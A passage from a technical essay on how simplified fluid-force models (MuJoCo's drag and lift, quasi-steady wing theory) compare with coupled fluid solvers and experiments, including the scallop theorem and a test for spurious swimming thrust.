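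| Kutta lift | $C_K\,\rho\,A_p\,(\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{n}})\,(\hat{\mathbf{n}}\times\mathbf{v})\times\mathbf{v}$ | $C_K$ = 1.0 |
| Magnus lift | $C_M\,\rho\,V\,\boldsymbol{\omega}\times\mathbf{v}$ | $C_M$ = 1.0 |
| Viscous resistance | $-6\pi\beta\,r\,\mathbf{v}$ | none |

Here $\mathbf{m}_A$ holds the added mass along each axis, $\circ$ denotes component-by-component multiplication, $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the rate of spin, $V$ is the volume and $r$ is the average radius. $A_p$ is meant to be the area the ellipsoid presents to the flow, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest such area. For a thin wing, $\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ points almost straight out of the broad side. Kutta lift arises when a body meets the flow at an angle, and Magnus lift arises when a body spins. The angular drag coefficient scales a torque that slows the spin.

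A ball presents the same area in every direction, and the formula gives it no Kutta lift, so the ellipsoid model removes both errors for the ball.

The default drag is high, partly by design. The developers found that viscous forces make the equations easier to solve stably, so they chose approximations that may overestimate the energy lost to the fluid. The drag formula omits the usual factor of one half, so the default of 0.5 corresponds to a conventional drag coefficient of 1.0. The measured coefficient for a smooth ball in a fast flow is usually between 0.4 and 0.5.

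Thin bodies get further excess drag, because the formula given for $A_p$ returns the area of the ellipsoid's outline in the outline's own tilted plane. The area facing the flow is smaller: it equals that area times the cosine of the tilt. A disc a hundred times wider than it is thick, moving at 10 degrees to its own plane, presents about a sixth of its face to the flow, but the formula returns nearly the whole face. With the default coefficients, this raises the drag by about 70%.

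Overestimating drag is a cautious error for a glider, because the glider comes down sooner than it should, but it's not obviously cautious for a swimmer that rows, because drag on the paddles provides thrust. If the formula overestimates drag on the paddles by more than on the hull, the swimmer goes too fast.

### Forces without a momentum balance

One might expect a crude fluid to let creatures extract free energy from it. Pure drag in a still fluid can't supply any. Under the simplest per-surface rule, the power that the fluid delivers to a face is

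$$\mathbf{F}\cdot\mathbf{v} = -k\,A\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{n})^2$$

which is never positive. The same holds for both drag terms in the inertia model. MuJoCo's two lift forces act at right angles to the velocity and so do no work, while added mass stores energy and later returns it.

(The time step can break this rule. If a program applies a strong drag to a light limb over too long a step, the limb reverses and can come out faster than it went in. MuJoCo recommends implicit integration for its fluid forces, which makes them much more stable.)

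A stateless model does not conserve momentum. A real flyer that weighs 1 newton and hovers for ten seconds has to give the air 10 kilogram-metres per second of downward momentum, equivalent to about eight cubic metres of air moving at 1 metre per second. In the model, the wing receives its lift but no air moves, so there is no downwash (the descending air beneath a lifting wing) and no wake for the next stroke to run into. The creature also doesn't have to supply the energy that the moving air would have carried off.

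That energy can be most of the cost of flying. Suppose the hovering flyer has a total wing area $S$ of 0.05 square metres, in air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. Its wings have a lift coefficient of 1 and a drag coefficient of 0.05. The quasi-steady formula gives the speed they need:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{\rho\,S\,C_L}} \approx 5.8 \text{ m/s}$$

Drag is a twentieth of lift, or 0.05 newtons, so hovering costs about 0.29 watts.

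Momentum theory, which engineers use for helicopter rotors, sets a lower limit on the real cost. Suppose the wings sweep out a disc of area $A$ and the air passes down through it at speed $w$. Far below the disc, the air ends up moving at $2w$. The mass flowing through each second is $\rho A w$, so the lift is $2\rho A w^2$, and the power is at least

$$P_{\min} = L\,w = \sqrt{\frac{L^3}{2\rho A}}$$

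For a disc of 0.1 square metres, the minimum power for hovering is about 2.0 watts, even for wings with no drag of their own. This is seven times the figure from the stateless model.

A search would also move in the wrong direction, because the true minimum power depends on the size of the disc, whereas the power calculated by the stateless model depends on the wing area and the coefficients. Packing ten times the wing area into the same disc lowers the calculated power to 0.09 watts but leaves the true minimum at 2.0 watts. The stateless model therefore favours designs like the 24-winged flyer that Furukawa and colleagues assembled. This example follows only from the formulas, and no one has reported a search that exploited the missing downwash in this way.

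MuJoCo's default coefficients happen to prevent a flyer from hovering on too little power. A thin wing that moves horizontally at a 45-degree angle gets a lift coefficient of 1 and a drag coefficient of about 1, so the same flyer would need 5.8 watts. The excess drag adds more power than the model omits by ignoring downwash. A user who replaces the defaults with the low drag of a good wing section, perhaps from wind-tunnel data, makes the wing more realistic but makes the power needed to hover much less realistic.

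The source of the coefficients therefore matters a lot. Experimenters often measure them on a model wing that revolves about its root like a propeller blade. By the time the readings settle, the wing is moving through air it has already pushed downward. In the example, air descending at 2 metres per second tilts the oncoming flow by nearly 20 degrees, which turns part of the lift into drag. The drag coefficient would be near 0.4 instead of 0.05, bringing the computed power to about 2.3 watts.

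This corrects the model only for wings like the one on the rig. The measured coefficient includes the downwash for one wing shape, one number of wings and one swept disc, and a search may change any of these. The correction also assumes fully developed downwash, so it can't account for the first strokes after take-off or for a wing that flies through another's wake.

### Letting the fluid move

Two-way coupling balances momentum automatically. At each time step, the body's surface sets the velocity of the fluid touching it, and the fluid's pressure and friction push back on the surface. Each push on the body has an equal and opposite push on the fluid. The program carries the resulting flow into the next step, where it acts on the body again.

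One might hope to keep the cheap formula and simply feed it the velocity of a simulated fluid. Lentine, Grétarsson and colleagues, in *Creature Control in a Fluid Environment*, explain why this fails. Real fluid can't pass through a solid, so right at the surface the fluid and the body have the same velocity in the perpendicular direction. A drag formula based on the difference between the two then gives zero. The velocity in such a formula has to be that of the fluid as it would have been without the body, which a coupled simulation doesn't contain. (In their paper, "one-way coupled" has the reverse of its meaning here: the creature stirs the fluid along a fixed motion and feels nothing back.)

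Lentine and colleagues gave their creatures controllers that adjust the joints at each step to raise or lower drag. In one test, a controller minimized the drag on a single jointed block in a steady stream. The block lined up with the stream under the simple force. In the simulated fluid it settled slightly off that line, where a stagnant pocket of fluid in front of it reduced the drag. They also built a squid-like, five-legged swimmer that drew in water and squirted it out. The jet alone hardly moved the swimmer, but it made good progress when its legs alternately trailed and spread in time with the jet. They note that the simple forces could not have produced this motion.

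Simulating the block took 0.03 seconds of computing per frame of animation with the simple force and 14 to 15 seconds with the fluid, though part of the longer time was spent letting the flow settle for the comparison. The squid-like swimmer took 83 seconds per frame. At 24 frames a second, that is more than half an hour of computing for each second of motion, not including any search.

Other animators coupled jointed bodies to water around the same time. *Fluid Simulation with Articulated Bodies* computes the joint torques needed to perform a given swimming stroke, such as crawl or butterfly, in simulated water. In *Articulated swimming creatures* (2011), Tan, Gu and colleagues had the computer find the stroke as well. They described each joint's motion as a periodic function and optimized these functions to make the creature swim straight without using more than a fixed amount of energy.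 At each step, their simulator solves one system of linear equations that makes the fluid and the body accelerate together where they touch and keeps the fluid's volume constant.

Tan and colleagues did this for a clownfish, an eel, a sea turtle, a manta ray, a frog and an invented animal. They kept the bodies fixed, so their search was much smaller than that of Sims, who evolved bodies and controllers together. They judged that the gaits of the five real animals matched nature well. This is encouraging, but resemblance is weak evidence of speed or of the energy a stroke would use in water.

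### Comparing a moving fluid with a still one

By 2022, graphics processors had made it practical to train a controller in this way. *FishGym* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) simulates a robotic fish with a lattice Boltzmann solver, which tracks how much fluid is moving in each of a few fixed directions at every grid point and needs only local calculations. The fish swims inside a box of a million cells that moves with it. One second of swimming takes about 3.5 seconds to compute on a single graphics card. Training converged within 10 hours, partly because the learning algorithm needed only 2,000 trials of 50 actions each, a hundredth of what Wang and colleagues used for each of their human swimmers.

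Liu and colleagues also compared the coupled simulation directly with a still-fluid model, the simplest per-surface rule with its single constant $k$. The fish had to follow a winding path about seven metres long. With an arbitrary value of $k$, it drifted badly in the turns and strayed from the path by 0.5 metres on average, compared with 0.03 metres in the coupled simulation.

The gap is weaker evidence against the per-surface model than it looks, because $k$ was arbitrary and the figures measure how well a fish can steer in each simulation, not how closely either simulation matches real water. When Liu and colleagues fitted $k$ to data from their own solver, the per-surface model gave a very similar result, so most of the problem for a single fish in calm water was the wrong value of $k$. The fitted model also ran much faster than the solver.

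In a second task, however, one fish follows another. In the coupled simulation, the follower learned to pass through the ring-shaped vortices behind the leader. In the per-surface model, it stayed in line behind the leader. No value of $k$ could change that, because the leader in that model leaves no wake for the follower to use.

Liu and colleagues say that FishGym's grid around the fish is too coarse for high accuracy and that its simplified fish would be hard to transfer to a robot. The travelling box also can't contain a large eddy from elsewhere. The paper gives the water's kinematic viscosity as 0.00089 square metres per second, about a thousand times the real value. Water's dynamic viscosity is 0.00089 pascal-seconds, so this may just be a units error. If the solver used that number, though, a 30-centimetre fish swimming at half a metre per second would have a Reynolds number of about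 170 instead of 170,000.

The best evidence for the still-fluid model comes from a physical robot. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* (2026) uses MuJoCo's stateless formulas to simulate a robotic fish whose tail bends when motors pull on tendons. Two recorded swims of the real robot were enough to fit five fluid parameters. The fitted model ran faster than real time and matched the robot at actuation frequencies it had not been fitted to. It also outperformed elongated body theory, a classical method that computes thrust from the sideways momentum a slender fish gives to the water along its length.

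This result is less surprising than the hovering example would suggest. A fish that cruises forward leaves its wake behind and rarely meets the water it has disturbed, while a hovering wing stays in its own downwash. Coefficients fitted to real swimming also include the average effect of the flow around the body. The fish robot kept the same body throughout, however. The fit gives good grounds for training a controller on that robot, but much weaker grounds for evolving a new tail, because the five coefficients would have to hold for shapes that have not been tested in water.

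### Moving water can also be wrong

In *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics*, Lee, Hu and colleagues tested two simulations of moving fluid against a real robot eel. The eel has six rigid segments, each 9.8 centimetres long, and swims in a square pool 122 centimetres across. One simulator was their own, which represents the fluid on a grid and solves for the fluid and robot together. The other was Genesis, an open-source robotics simulator, with its particle-based fluid. Both had a resolution of one centimetre.

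Lee and colleagues ran the same undulating gait at four amplitudes, with 20 trials of the real robot at each, and compared the path of its head with the simulations. At the largest amplitude, the grid method's error was up to 75% lower than the particle method's. The eel simulated with particles made little forward progress, even though its water moved and pushed back. They attribute this to how poorly the particle method conserves the fluid's volume. Water that can be compressed gives way in front of a fin instead of pushing back. The particle method might do better with finer particles, but the result shows that two-way coupling does not guarantee an accurate simulation.

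They then used their simulator to search for a C-start, the escape manoeuvre in which a fish curls into a C and whips itself straight. The goal was to turn the eel by 90 degrees, and a gradient-based optimizer adjusted five bending angles and the phase and wavelength of the wave that follows. When the real robot played back the optimized motion, it completed the turn and travelled somewhat further than in the simulation. In the particle fluid, the same commands produced little sideways movement and an incomplete turn.

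Simulating three seconds of this manoeuvre took 261 seconds on a 28-core desktop processor, even though the simulation is two-dimensional. That is fast enough for a search over seven numbers, but too slow for training a neural network over millions of steps unless the method gets much faster.

In *Learning to Control Free-Form Soft Swimmers*, Hu, Qu and colleagues save time by coupling the fluid and the soft body more loosely, updating each in turn instead of solving for both together. Their program trains a controller on a grid of 8.4 million cells in a few hours. Of the twelve shapes they tried, including a jellyfish, an eel and a torus, ten learned to swim forward. The torus twists into a figure of eight and spins as it swims. None of these swimmers has a physical counterpart yet, and Hu and colleagues call transfer to real soft robots a formidable challenge.

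Hu and colleagues did check for one error that a better fluid model can't fix. Their controllers work by changing the shape the body tends to return to, and a careless implementation could push the body along directly. The researchers therefore removed the fluid's effect and confirmed that the actuation alone added no momentum. Sims's creatures that moved by hitting themselves would have failed this check.

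## Judging gaits built on back-and-forth strokes

A swimmer can pass the momentum check that Hu and colleagues ran even if its speed comes from the drag formula. This is clearest in very simple gaits, such as reciprocal strokes, in which the body's cycle of shapes looks the same played backwards, apart from its timing. A scallop that opens slowly and snaps shut makes a reciprocal stroke, as does any rigid creature with a single joint that swings back and forth. Whether such a stroke produces net movement depends on inertia and the exact form of the drag, both of which fast fluid models simplify.

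### The scallop theorem

In 1977 the physicist Edward Purcell pointed out that a microscopic scallop could not swim, however it timed its strokes. The proof for a single hinge is short. Let the hinge angle be $\theta$ and let the body move along a line at speed $U$. If the fluid's forces are linear in velocity, the total force on the body is

$$-R(\theta)\,U - S(\theta)\,\dot\theta$$

where $R$ is the resistance to towing the body with its hinge locked, and $S$ is the force that comes from moving the hinge. Without inertia the forces must balance at every instant, so the total is zero and

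$$U = F(\theta)\,\dot\theta, \qquad F(\theta) = -\frac{S(\theta)}{R(\theta)}$$

The distance covered in one cycle is then

$$\Delta x = \int F(\theta)\,\dot\theta\,dt = \oint F(\theta)\,d\theta = 0$$

because the hinge ends at the angle where it started. Time has dropped out of the integral, so opening slowly and closing fast doesn't help.

With more joints, the speed is a sum of such terms, one per joint, and the distance depends only on the path the body traces through its possible shapes. A reciprocal stroke retraces its path on the way back, so the two halves cancel. Two joints that move out of step trace a loop, which can produce net motion.

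According to Lauga (2010), in *Life around the scallop theorem*, the theorem assumes a single swimmer, no inertia, no outside force, and a still fluid whose viscosity doesn't change with how fast it is sheared. Dropping any of these assumptions can let a reciprocal swimmer move. For instance, two reciprocal swimmers side by side can make progress if they beat out of step and each uses the flow the other creates.

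The theorem also applies to the shapes the body takes, which may differ from the motor commands. A rigid filament wagged up and down at one end doesn't move forward, but a flexible one bends one way going up and the other way coming down, so a wave runs along it and pushes it forward. Anyone judging a soft robot therefore has to record its body's shape as it moves, because a symmetrical muscle signal can produce a stroke that isn't reciprocal.

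### Quadratic drag without inertia

One might expect quadratic drag to rescue the scallop, since it rewards fast movement. On its own it doesn't. Suppose each part $i$ of the body feels a drag $-c_i|v_i|v_i$, where $v_i = U + g_i(\theta)\,\dot\theta$ combines the body's speed with the part's own movement. Without inertia,

$$\sum_i c_i\,|v_i|\,v_i = 0$$

Multiplying $U$ and $\dot\theta$ by the same number $\lambda$, positive or negative, multiplies every term by $\lambda|\lambda|$, so the sum is still zero. The body's speed therefore still equals the rate of shape change times a function of shape, and the integral is zero as before.

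For example, suppose a body slides a flat paddle backward by 10 centimetres and then returns it. If the body and paddle have the same drag coefficient and frontal area, the body moves forward 5 centimetres during the push and back 5 centimetres during the return, however fast each stroke is.

The argument needs every part to follow the same power law. MuJoCo's simpler fluid model doesn't meet this condition, because the balance between its quadratic and linear terms shifts with speed. In an extreme case, the paddle feels only quadratic drag and the body only linear drag. Let $V$ be the speed at which the two drags would be equal. If the paddle pushes back at speed $V$ relative to the body, the body advances by 38% of the stroke length. If the paddle then returns at a fifth of that speed, the body slips back by only 15%. The swimmer gains almost a quarter of a stroke length per cycle without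 any inertia in the equations. (In MuJoCo the nearest equivalent is a large paddle on a small body, because the quadratic term grows with area and the linear term with length.)

Such a gain may be real, since actual drag makes the same shift. But drag shifts because the fluid's inertia starts to matter, and that inertia has other effects that the two-term formula leaves out.

### A heavy body with a fast and a slow stroke

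Body inertia combined with quadratic drag breaks the theorem much more visibly. Suppose the body is so heavy that it stays nearly at rest during a stroke. Its flat paddle has an area of 0.01 square metres and a drag coefficient of 1, and moves face-on through 0.1 metres of water in each direction. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the drag is $5v^2$ newtons. A push at 1 metre per second produces 5 newtons for 0.1 seconds, an impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds. A return at 0.2 metres per second produces 0.2 newtons for 0.5 seconds, an impulse of 0.1 newton-seconds in the opposite direction. Each cycle gives the body 0.4 newton-seconds of forward momentum.

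The impulse of one pass over a distance $d$ is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,C_d A\,v^2\cdot\frac{d}{v} = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,C_d A\,v\,d$$

so the faster pass always wins. With linear drag $bv$, the impulse is $bv\cdot d/v = bd$ at any speed, and the two passes cancel exactly. The mass matters because a heavy body adds up the forces over time. A light one would lurch forward during the push and lose the same distance on the return.

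This propulsion is real at the scale of the example, because the paddle's Reynolds number is about 100,000 on the push and 20,000 on the return, and drag on a flat plate is close to quadratic at those values. The figure of 0.4 newton-seconds is much less certain. A disc of the paddle's area has an added mass of about 0.48 kilograms, and bringing that mass up to speed takes 0.48 newton-seconds, nearly as much as the drag impulse of the whole push. An added-mass formula returns all of this impulse when the paddle stops, but in real water a vortex carries some of it away. The paddle also travels only its own width before coming back through water it has just disturbed, so steady-flow drag is a poor guide to the forces.

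If everything shrinks a thousandfold, so that the paddle is 0.1 millimetres wide and pushes at 1 millimetre per second, the Reynolds number is 0.1. Real drag is then nearly linear, and the paddle should make almost no net progress. The quadratic formula still predicts the same progress per cycle relative to the swimmer's size, because mass shrinks with the cube of length and drag with the square of length times the square of speed, so the shape of the motion stays the same. A search for microscopic swimmers using this formula could therefore settle on a fast-and-slow stroke that would fail in water. That would be an exploit in the full sense, although none of the evolutionary studies described earlier reports one.

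### Drag that depends on direction

An open cup breaks the theorem without any inertia or clever timing. Engineering handbooks put the drag coefficient of a thin hemispherical cup at roughly 1.4 with the hollow side leading and 0.4 with the rounded side leading, which is why a cup anemometer turns in the wind. Replace the flat paddle with a cup of the same frontal area, hollow side toward the rear, and give the body an equal area with a coefficient of 1 in both directions. If the cup's drag coefficient is $C$, the inertialess balance moves the body by a fraction

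$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1/C}}$$

of the stroke. For a 10-centimetre stroke, that is 5.4 centimetres forward on the push and 3.9 back on the return. The swimmer gains about 1.5 centimetres per cycle at any speed. If the body is heavy instead, and the cup moves at 1 metre per second both ways, the impulses are 0.7 and 0.2 newton-seconds.

The handbook drag coefficients of 1.4 and 0.4 come from fast flows, where the water separates differently from the two sides of the cup. At very low Reynolds numbers, the equations of motion are linear, so reversing the cup's velocity exactly reverses every force, and the drag is equally strong in both directions whatever the cup's shape. A program that applies these coefficients to a bacterium-sized cup would produce a swimmer that could not swim in real water.

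This error can also arise by accident. Suppose a program applies normal drag only to leading faces, and a limb is a wedge with a flat back and sides at 30 degrees to its direction of travel. The wedge has a quarter as much resistance point-first as flat side first if drag is quadratic, and half as much if drag is linear, so a linear formula doesn't guarantee that the theorem holds. Applying the force to trailing faces as well makes resistance equal in both directions. MuJoCo's boxes and ellipsoids have the same front and back, so their drag doesn't have this problem.

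### How much inertia a real swimmer needs

Reciprocal swimming works for large animals, so there must be a scale at which it starts to work. *Transition from ciliary to flapping mode in a swimming mollusc* (Childress and Dudley, 2004) looked for that scale in *Clione antarctica*, a shell-less sea snail about 6 millimetres long that can swim with either tiny beating hairs (cilia) or a pair of wings. The wings were faster above a swimming Reynolds number of somewhere between 5 and 20. For a Reynolds number based on the wingbeat, $\omega L^2/\nu$ (beat frequency times body length squared, divided by kinematic viscosity), the minimum for flapping seemed to be about 12.

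The data are scattered, partly because the animals' effort varied a lot. The cilia may have kept working during flapping, and the wings slapped against the body, so the stroke wasn't perfectly reciprocal. A laboratory wing avoids these problems. Vandenberghe, Zhang and Childress (2004), in *Symmetry breaking leads to forward flapping flight*, drove a flat steel wing up and down in water while leaving it free to rotate around a vertical shaft. Nothing in the mechanism pushed it sideways. At low frequencies it didn't rotate. At about 1.9 beats a second, a Reynolds number near 500, it began to rotate on its own, in either direction with about equal probability. It then kept rotating until the Reynolds number was lowered below 390.

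Bearing friction accounted for much of that threshold. Vandenberghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in thicker mixtures of water and glycerol, where friction mattered less, and estimated that a frictionless wing would start at a value between 20 and 55.

Childress and Dudley had argued that every reciprocal flapper has a threshold of this kind. Lauga (2007), in *Continuous breakdown of Purcell's scallop theorem with inertia*, showed that this is too strong. He considered a small sphere that an outside force shakes back and forth, in surroundings or with a motion that isn't symmetrical. The sphere drifts sideways at any Reynolds number above zero:

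| What breaks the symmetry | Mean drift divided by peak shaking speed | Value at $Re$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby wall | $\tfrac{3}{64}Re$ | 0.05% |
| The sphere also spins back and forth in step | $\tfrac{1}{12}Re$ | 0.08% |
| The surrounding fluid shears back and forth in step | $0.19\,Re^{1/2}$ | 1.9% |

The earlier argument ruled out swimming at a speed that stays above zero as inertia vanishes, but not at a speed that falls to zero along with the inertia. The two views differ little in practice, because Lauga's drifts are tiny at small Reynolds numbers and the efficiency is even worse. Reciprocal strokes therefore become worthwhile only near a Reynolds number of 1.

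The force that makes the spinning sphere drift is $\pi a^3\rho\,\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{U}$, where $a$ is the radius, $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ the spin and $\mathbf{U}$ the velocity. MuJoCo's Magnus lift has the same form, but its default coefficient makes it a third larger. Reversing both the spin and the velocity leaves this force unchanged, so it doesn't cancel over a reciprocal cycle. MuJoCo's stateless fluid model therefore reproduces a real failure of the theorem, though the sphere drifts a third too fast.

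### When the body coasts and the fluid does not

A dense swimmer can have plenty of inertia while the fluid around it has almost none. In *Reciprocal locomotion of dense swimmers in Stokes flow*, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Lauga (2008) kept the fluid forces strictly linear and gave the body mass. They found that lopsided swimmers then move, at a speed proportional to

$$Re_p = \frac{\rho_p a^2\omega}{\mu}$$

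where $\rho_p$ is the body's density, $a$ its size, $\omega$ the frequency of the stroke and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. Their examples include a dense scallop made of two hinged rods and a pair of unequal spheres that move together and apart.

Linear drag exactly cancelled the fast-and-slow trick for the flat paddle because the paddle kept its angle, so its resistance never changed. When the resistance $R(\theta)$ varies during the cycle, a heavy swimmer can gain more distance by coasting while $R$ is low than it loses while $R$ is high, even under linear drag.

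Hubert, Trosman and colleagues (2020), in *The Scallop Theorem and Swimming at the Mesoscale*, built the two-sphere version. They floated pairs of magnetic beads, 0.4 to 0.8 millimetres in radius, on water and used an oscillating magnetic field to vary the gap between them. Pairs of identical beads did not swim. Unequal pairs swam with the smaller bead in front at up to 15 micrometres per second, at a Reynolds number of around 0.01. At that speed, a pair needs about 250 strokes to travel its own length.

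The explanation is that the beads have different coasting times. The coasting time, $m/(6\pi\eta a)$, is how long a bead of mass $m$ and radius $a$ takes to slow down in a fluid of viscosity $\eta$. In water it is about 0.4 seconds for a 0.5-millimetre bead of this density and 1.1 seconds for a 0.8-millimetre one, so the larger bead lags further behind the force on it. The distance between the beads still goes back and forth along a single path, but their positions in the water trace a loop.

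The theories disagree about which sphere goes in front. Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Lauga's formula predicts that the larger sphere leads when its radius is more than 2.6 times that of the smaller, whereas Hubert and colleagues' formula has the smaller one leading at every size ratio, if the densities are equal. The experiments went only up to a ratio of 2, so they can't settle the disagreement, but a direct calculation from the force balance supports Hubert and colleagues' formula.

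Predicting which way a swimmer will go becomes harder once the fluid has inertia too. In *Reciprocal swimming at intermediate Reynolds number*, Derr, Dombrowski and colleagues (2022) calculated how a pair of spheres moves under small oscillations when both the spheres and the fluid have inertia. The pair swims toward the smaller sphere at low fluid inertia and toward the more massive one at high fluid inertia. Part of the cause is streaming, a steady flow that an oscillating body creates around itself. Derr and colleagues point out that an earlier model with added mass but no streaming predicted motion only toward the smaller sphere. A simulator with a good added-mass formula but no streaming could therefore predict the wrong direction for such a swimmer.

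### What small animals do

Reciprocal swimming is possible above a Reynolds number of about 10, but animals in that range don't necessarily use it. Lara, Sharadhi and colleagues (2025), in *Forces and symmetry breaking of a living meso-swimmer*, held 129 brine shrimp larvae by suction on the tip of a thin glass pipette and measured their swimming force from how far the pipette bent. The larvae row with a pair of antennae. The researchers tracked each antenna's tip and divided the area enclosed by its path by the area that a straight antenna would sweep, a ratio that is zero for a perfectly reciprocal stroke.

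The score rose as the Reynolds number increased to about 4, then stayed level until the Reynolds number reached about 12, when the growing animals switch to a different gait that uses more limbs. Over that range they never swam reciprocally, although they could have. Their propulsive force, scaled for size, viscosity and beat frequency, grew in proportion to the score.

Mayfly nymphs pump water with rows of gill plates. *Biomemetic pumping by gill plate arrays* reports that their strokes are strongly asymmetric at a Reynolds number of 5 and more reciprocal by 21. Across aquatic animals, *Kinematics of the Mayfly Nymph Gill Array* (Sensenig, 2009) reports that only rowing occurs below a Reynolds number of 1 and that flapping predominates above 100. A simulated creature that moves well with a purely reciprocal stroke at a Reynolds number of 2 would not fit this pattern, which is a good reason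 to check its fluid model before trusting the gait.

### Thrust that a still fluid leaves out

A stateless model can also make the opposite mistake and predict no thrust where water would supply it, as with Vandenberghe and colleagues' wing. Under normal drag alone, the force on a horizontal plate moving up and down is exactly vertical, so the simulated wing would not move horizontally at any frequency. The real wing sheds two counter-rotating eddies per beat, in the pattern typical of thrust, and while it speeds up, an eddy left over from the previous stroke also pushes it. A quasi-steady lift term recovers some of the thrust, because lift tilts forward once the wing is moving forward, but with fixed coefficients it can't reproduce a threshold that depends on the Reynolds number.

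Iima and Yanagita (2001), in *A Bifurcation of a Two-Dimensional Symmetric Flapping Model*, tested how much a flapper gains from vortices left by its earlier strokes. They simulated a two-dimensional butterfly flapping its wings symmetrically up and down without gravity, and deleted each vortex after a set time. When vortices lasted a full beat, one left by the upstroke stayed under the wings and strengthened the next downstroke, so the butterfly gained lift and moved off. When vortices lasted less than about 0.62 of a beat, the average lift during the second beat almost vanished.

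With a vortex lifetime of 0.6 beats, the butterfly eventually settled to no net motion, but with 0.5 it settled into a steady drift. Thrust therefore isn't proportional to how long the model keeps vortices, and the behaviour of a model that keeps none is hard to predict from one that keeps them briefly.

The magnetic beads would also fail in a stateless model. Their motion depends on each bead disturbing the water around the other, and if the model gives each bead only its own Stokes drag, their average speed is exactly zero. Missing a real swimmer is less embarrassing than accepting a false one, but it can make a search discard good designs. Johnson and colleagues, for example, evolved swimmers that moved in a particle fluid but not under a drag model.

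### A test for a suspicious gait

Someone with a simulated swimmer can find out where its thrust comes from by changing three things, one at a time. The first step is to record the joint angles, or the whole surface of a soft body, and replay them as a fixed motion. Otherwise a change in mass or drag will also change the stroke. The three changes are:

- Retime the stroke so that the body passes through each shape at the same speed out and back. (For a stroke that isn't reciprocal, run the whole cycle at an even pace.)
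- Cut the mass and moments of inertia of every part to a hundredth or less. Added mass counts as inertia too, and MuJoCo's ellipsoid model has no coefficient for switching it off.
- Replace the drag with a linear law that has the same coefficient in opposite directions, matched to the original force at a typical speed.

Each source of thrust responds differently:

| Source of thrust | Equal speeds out and back | Very light body | Linear, two-way drag |
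|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reciprocal stroke, such as a travelling wave | survives | survives | survives |
| Fast push and slow return with a heavy body | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes |
| Different drag in opposite directions, as for the cup | survives | survives | vanishes |
| Mixture of linear and quadratic drag | vanishes | survives | vanishes |
| Heavy body whose resistance changes with its shape | survives | vanishes | survives |

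Real gaits often combine several of these, so a drop in speed is more likely than a complete stop. Slowing the whole gait down can't replace cutting the mass, because under purely quadratic drag a neutrally buoyant swimmer covers the same distance per cycle at any tempo, even one so slow that it would not advance in real water.

If the thrust vanishes under linear drag, the next step is to calculate the Reynolds number of the moving limb. Well below 1, the thrust is almost certainly false. Between 1 and about 50, it could be real, but its size and even its direction depend on details that stateless models leave out. At higher values, the mechanism is probably sound, but the speed still needs checking in moving water. The heavy swimmer with the flat paddle and its copy a thousand times smaller both lose their thrust under all three changes, but only the small one would be stuck in a real tank.

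## Optimizing flapping wings with quasi-steady aerodynamics

A hovering insect sweeps its wings back and forth along nearly the same arc. Each wing flips over at the ends of the arc, which makes the stroke non-reciprocal: the same edge leads both ways, and the wing pushes air downward on both passes. About a dozen numbers describe such a stroke, including how far and how often the wing sweeps, how steeply it tilts and when it flips. Many researchers have searched for the best combination using quasi-steady forces, which take less computation than a flow solver.

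### Adding up the strips

The usual method is blade-element theory, which engineers first developed for propellers. It has five steps:

1. Cut the wing into narrow strips that run from the front edge to the back edge.
2. Find the speed of each strip. A strip at distance $r$ from the hinge moves at $r\dot\phi$, where $\dot\phi$ is the rate at which the wing sweeps.
3. Find the angle of attack $\alpha$ between the strip and its direction of motion.
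4. Look up the lift and drag coefficients for that angle and calculate the strip's lift and drag.
5. Add up the strips at each instant, then average over a wingbeat.

On a flat, rigid wing all strips have the same angle of attack, so the lift of the whole wing is

$$L(t)=\tfrac12\,\rho\,\dot\phi(t)^2\,C_L(\alpha(t))\int_0^R r^2\,c(r)\,dr$$

where $R$ is the length of the wing and $c(r)$ is its chord, the width from front edge to back edge.

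The coefficients come from experiments. In 1999 Dickinson, Lehmann and Sane, in *Wing Rotation and the Aerodynamic Basis of Insect Flight*, reported forces on a robotic fruit-fly wing. The wing was about a hundred times life size and moved slowly through a tank of mineral oil, which gave it roughly the Reynolds number of a real fly's wing. Two simple curves fit their measurements, with $\alpha$ in degrees:

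$$C_L = 0.225+1.58\,\sin(2.13\,\alpha-7.2), \qquad C_D = 1.92-1.55\,\cos(2.04\,\alpha-9.82)$$

The table gives values from these curves. Its last column is the power needed to hover, relative to the power at 45 degrees. A wing with a lower lift coefficient has to move faster to carry the same weight, so the power is proportional to $C_D/C_L^{3/2}$.

| Angle of attack | $C_L$ | $C_D$ | Relative power to hover |
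|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 25° | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 30° | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 45° | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.59 | 2.51 | 1.79 |

Lift therefore peaks near 45 degrees, but hovering is cheapest near 25.

A rectangular wing 2.5 millimetres long and 0.7 wide, roughly the size of a fruit fly's, that sweeps through 140 degrees 218 times a second would turn at about 1,670 radians per second in mid-stroke. If it is divided into five equal strips, the middle of the innermost strip moves at 0.42 metres per second and the middle of the outermost at 3.8. At an angle of 45 degrees, the strips produce 0.07, 0.6, 1.7, 3.2 and 5.4 micronewtons of lift, from the innermost to the outermost, so the outer fifth of the wing produces almost half of the 10.9 total.

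For a sinusoidal sweep, the mean of the squared speed is half its peak value, so each wing averages about 5.5 micronewtons over the beat and the pair about 10.9. A fly of one milligram weighs 9.8, so the wings can carry it with about a tenth to spare. (This holds the angle at 45 degrees throughout and ignores the flips.)

### What the coefficients leave out

An aeroplane wing stalls well before it is tilted to 45 degrees. On an insect's wing, the air separates at the front edge and rolls up into a leading-edge vortex, a tight swirl that lies along the top of the wing. The low pressure inside this vortex produces much of the lift. If a wing moves in a straight line, the vortex grows and breaks away, and that lift is lost. But the vortex can stay attached to a wing that swings around a hinge, so experimenters can measure a steady lift coefficient even at 45 degrees.

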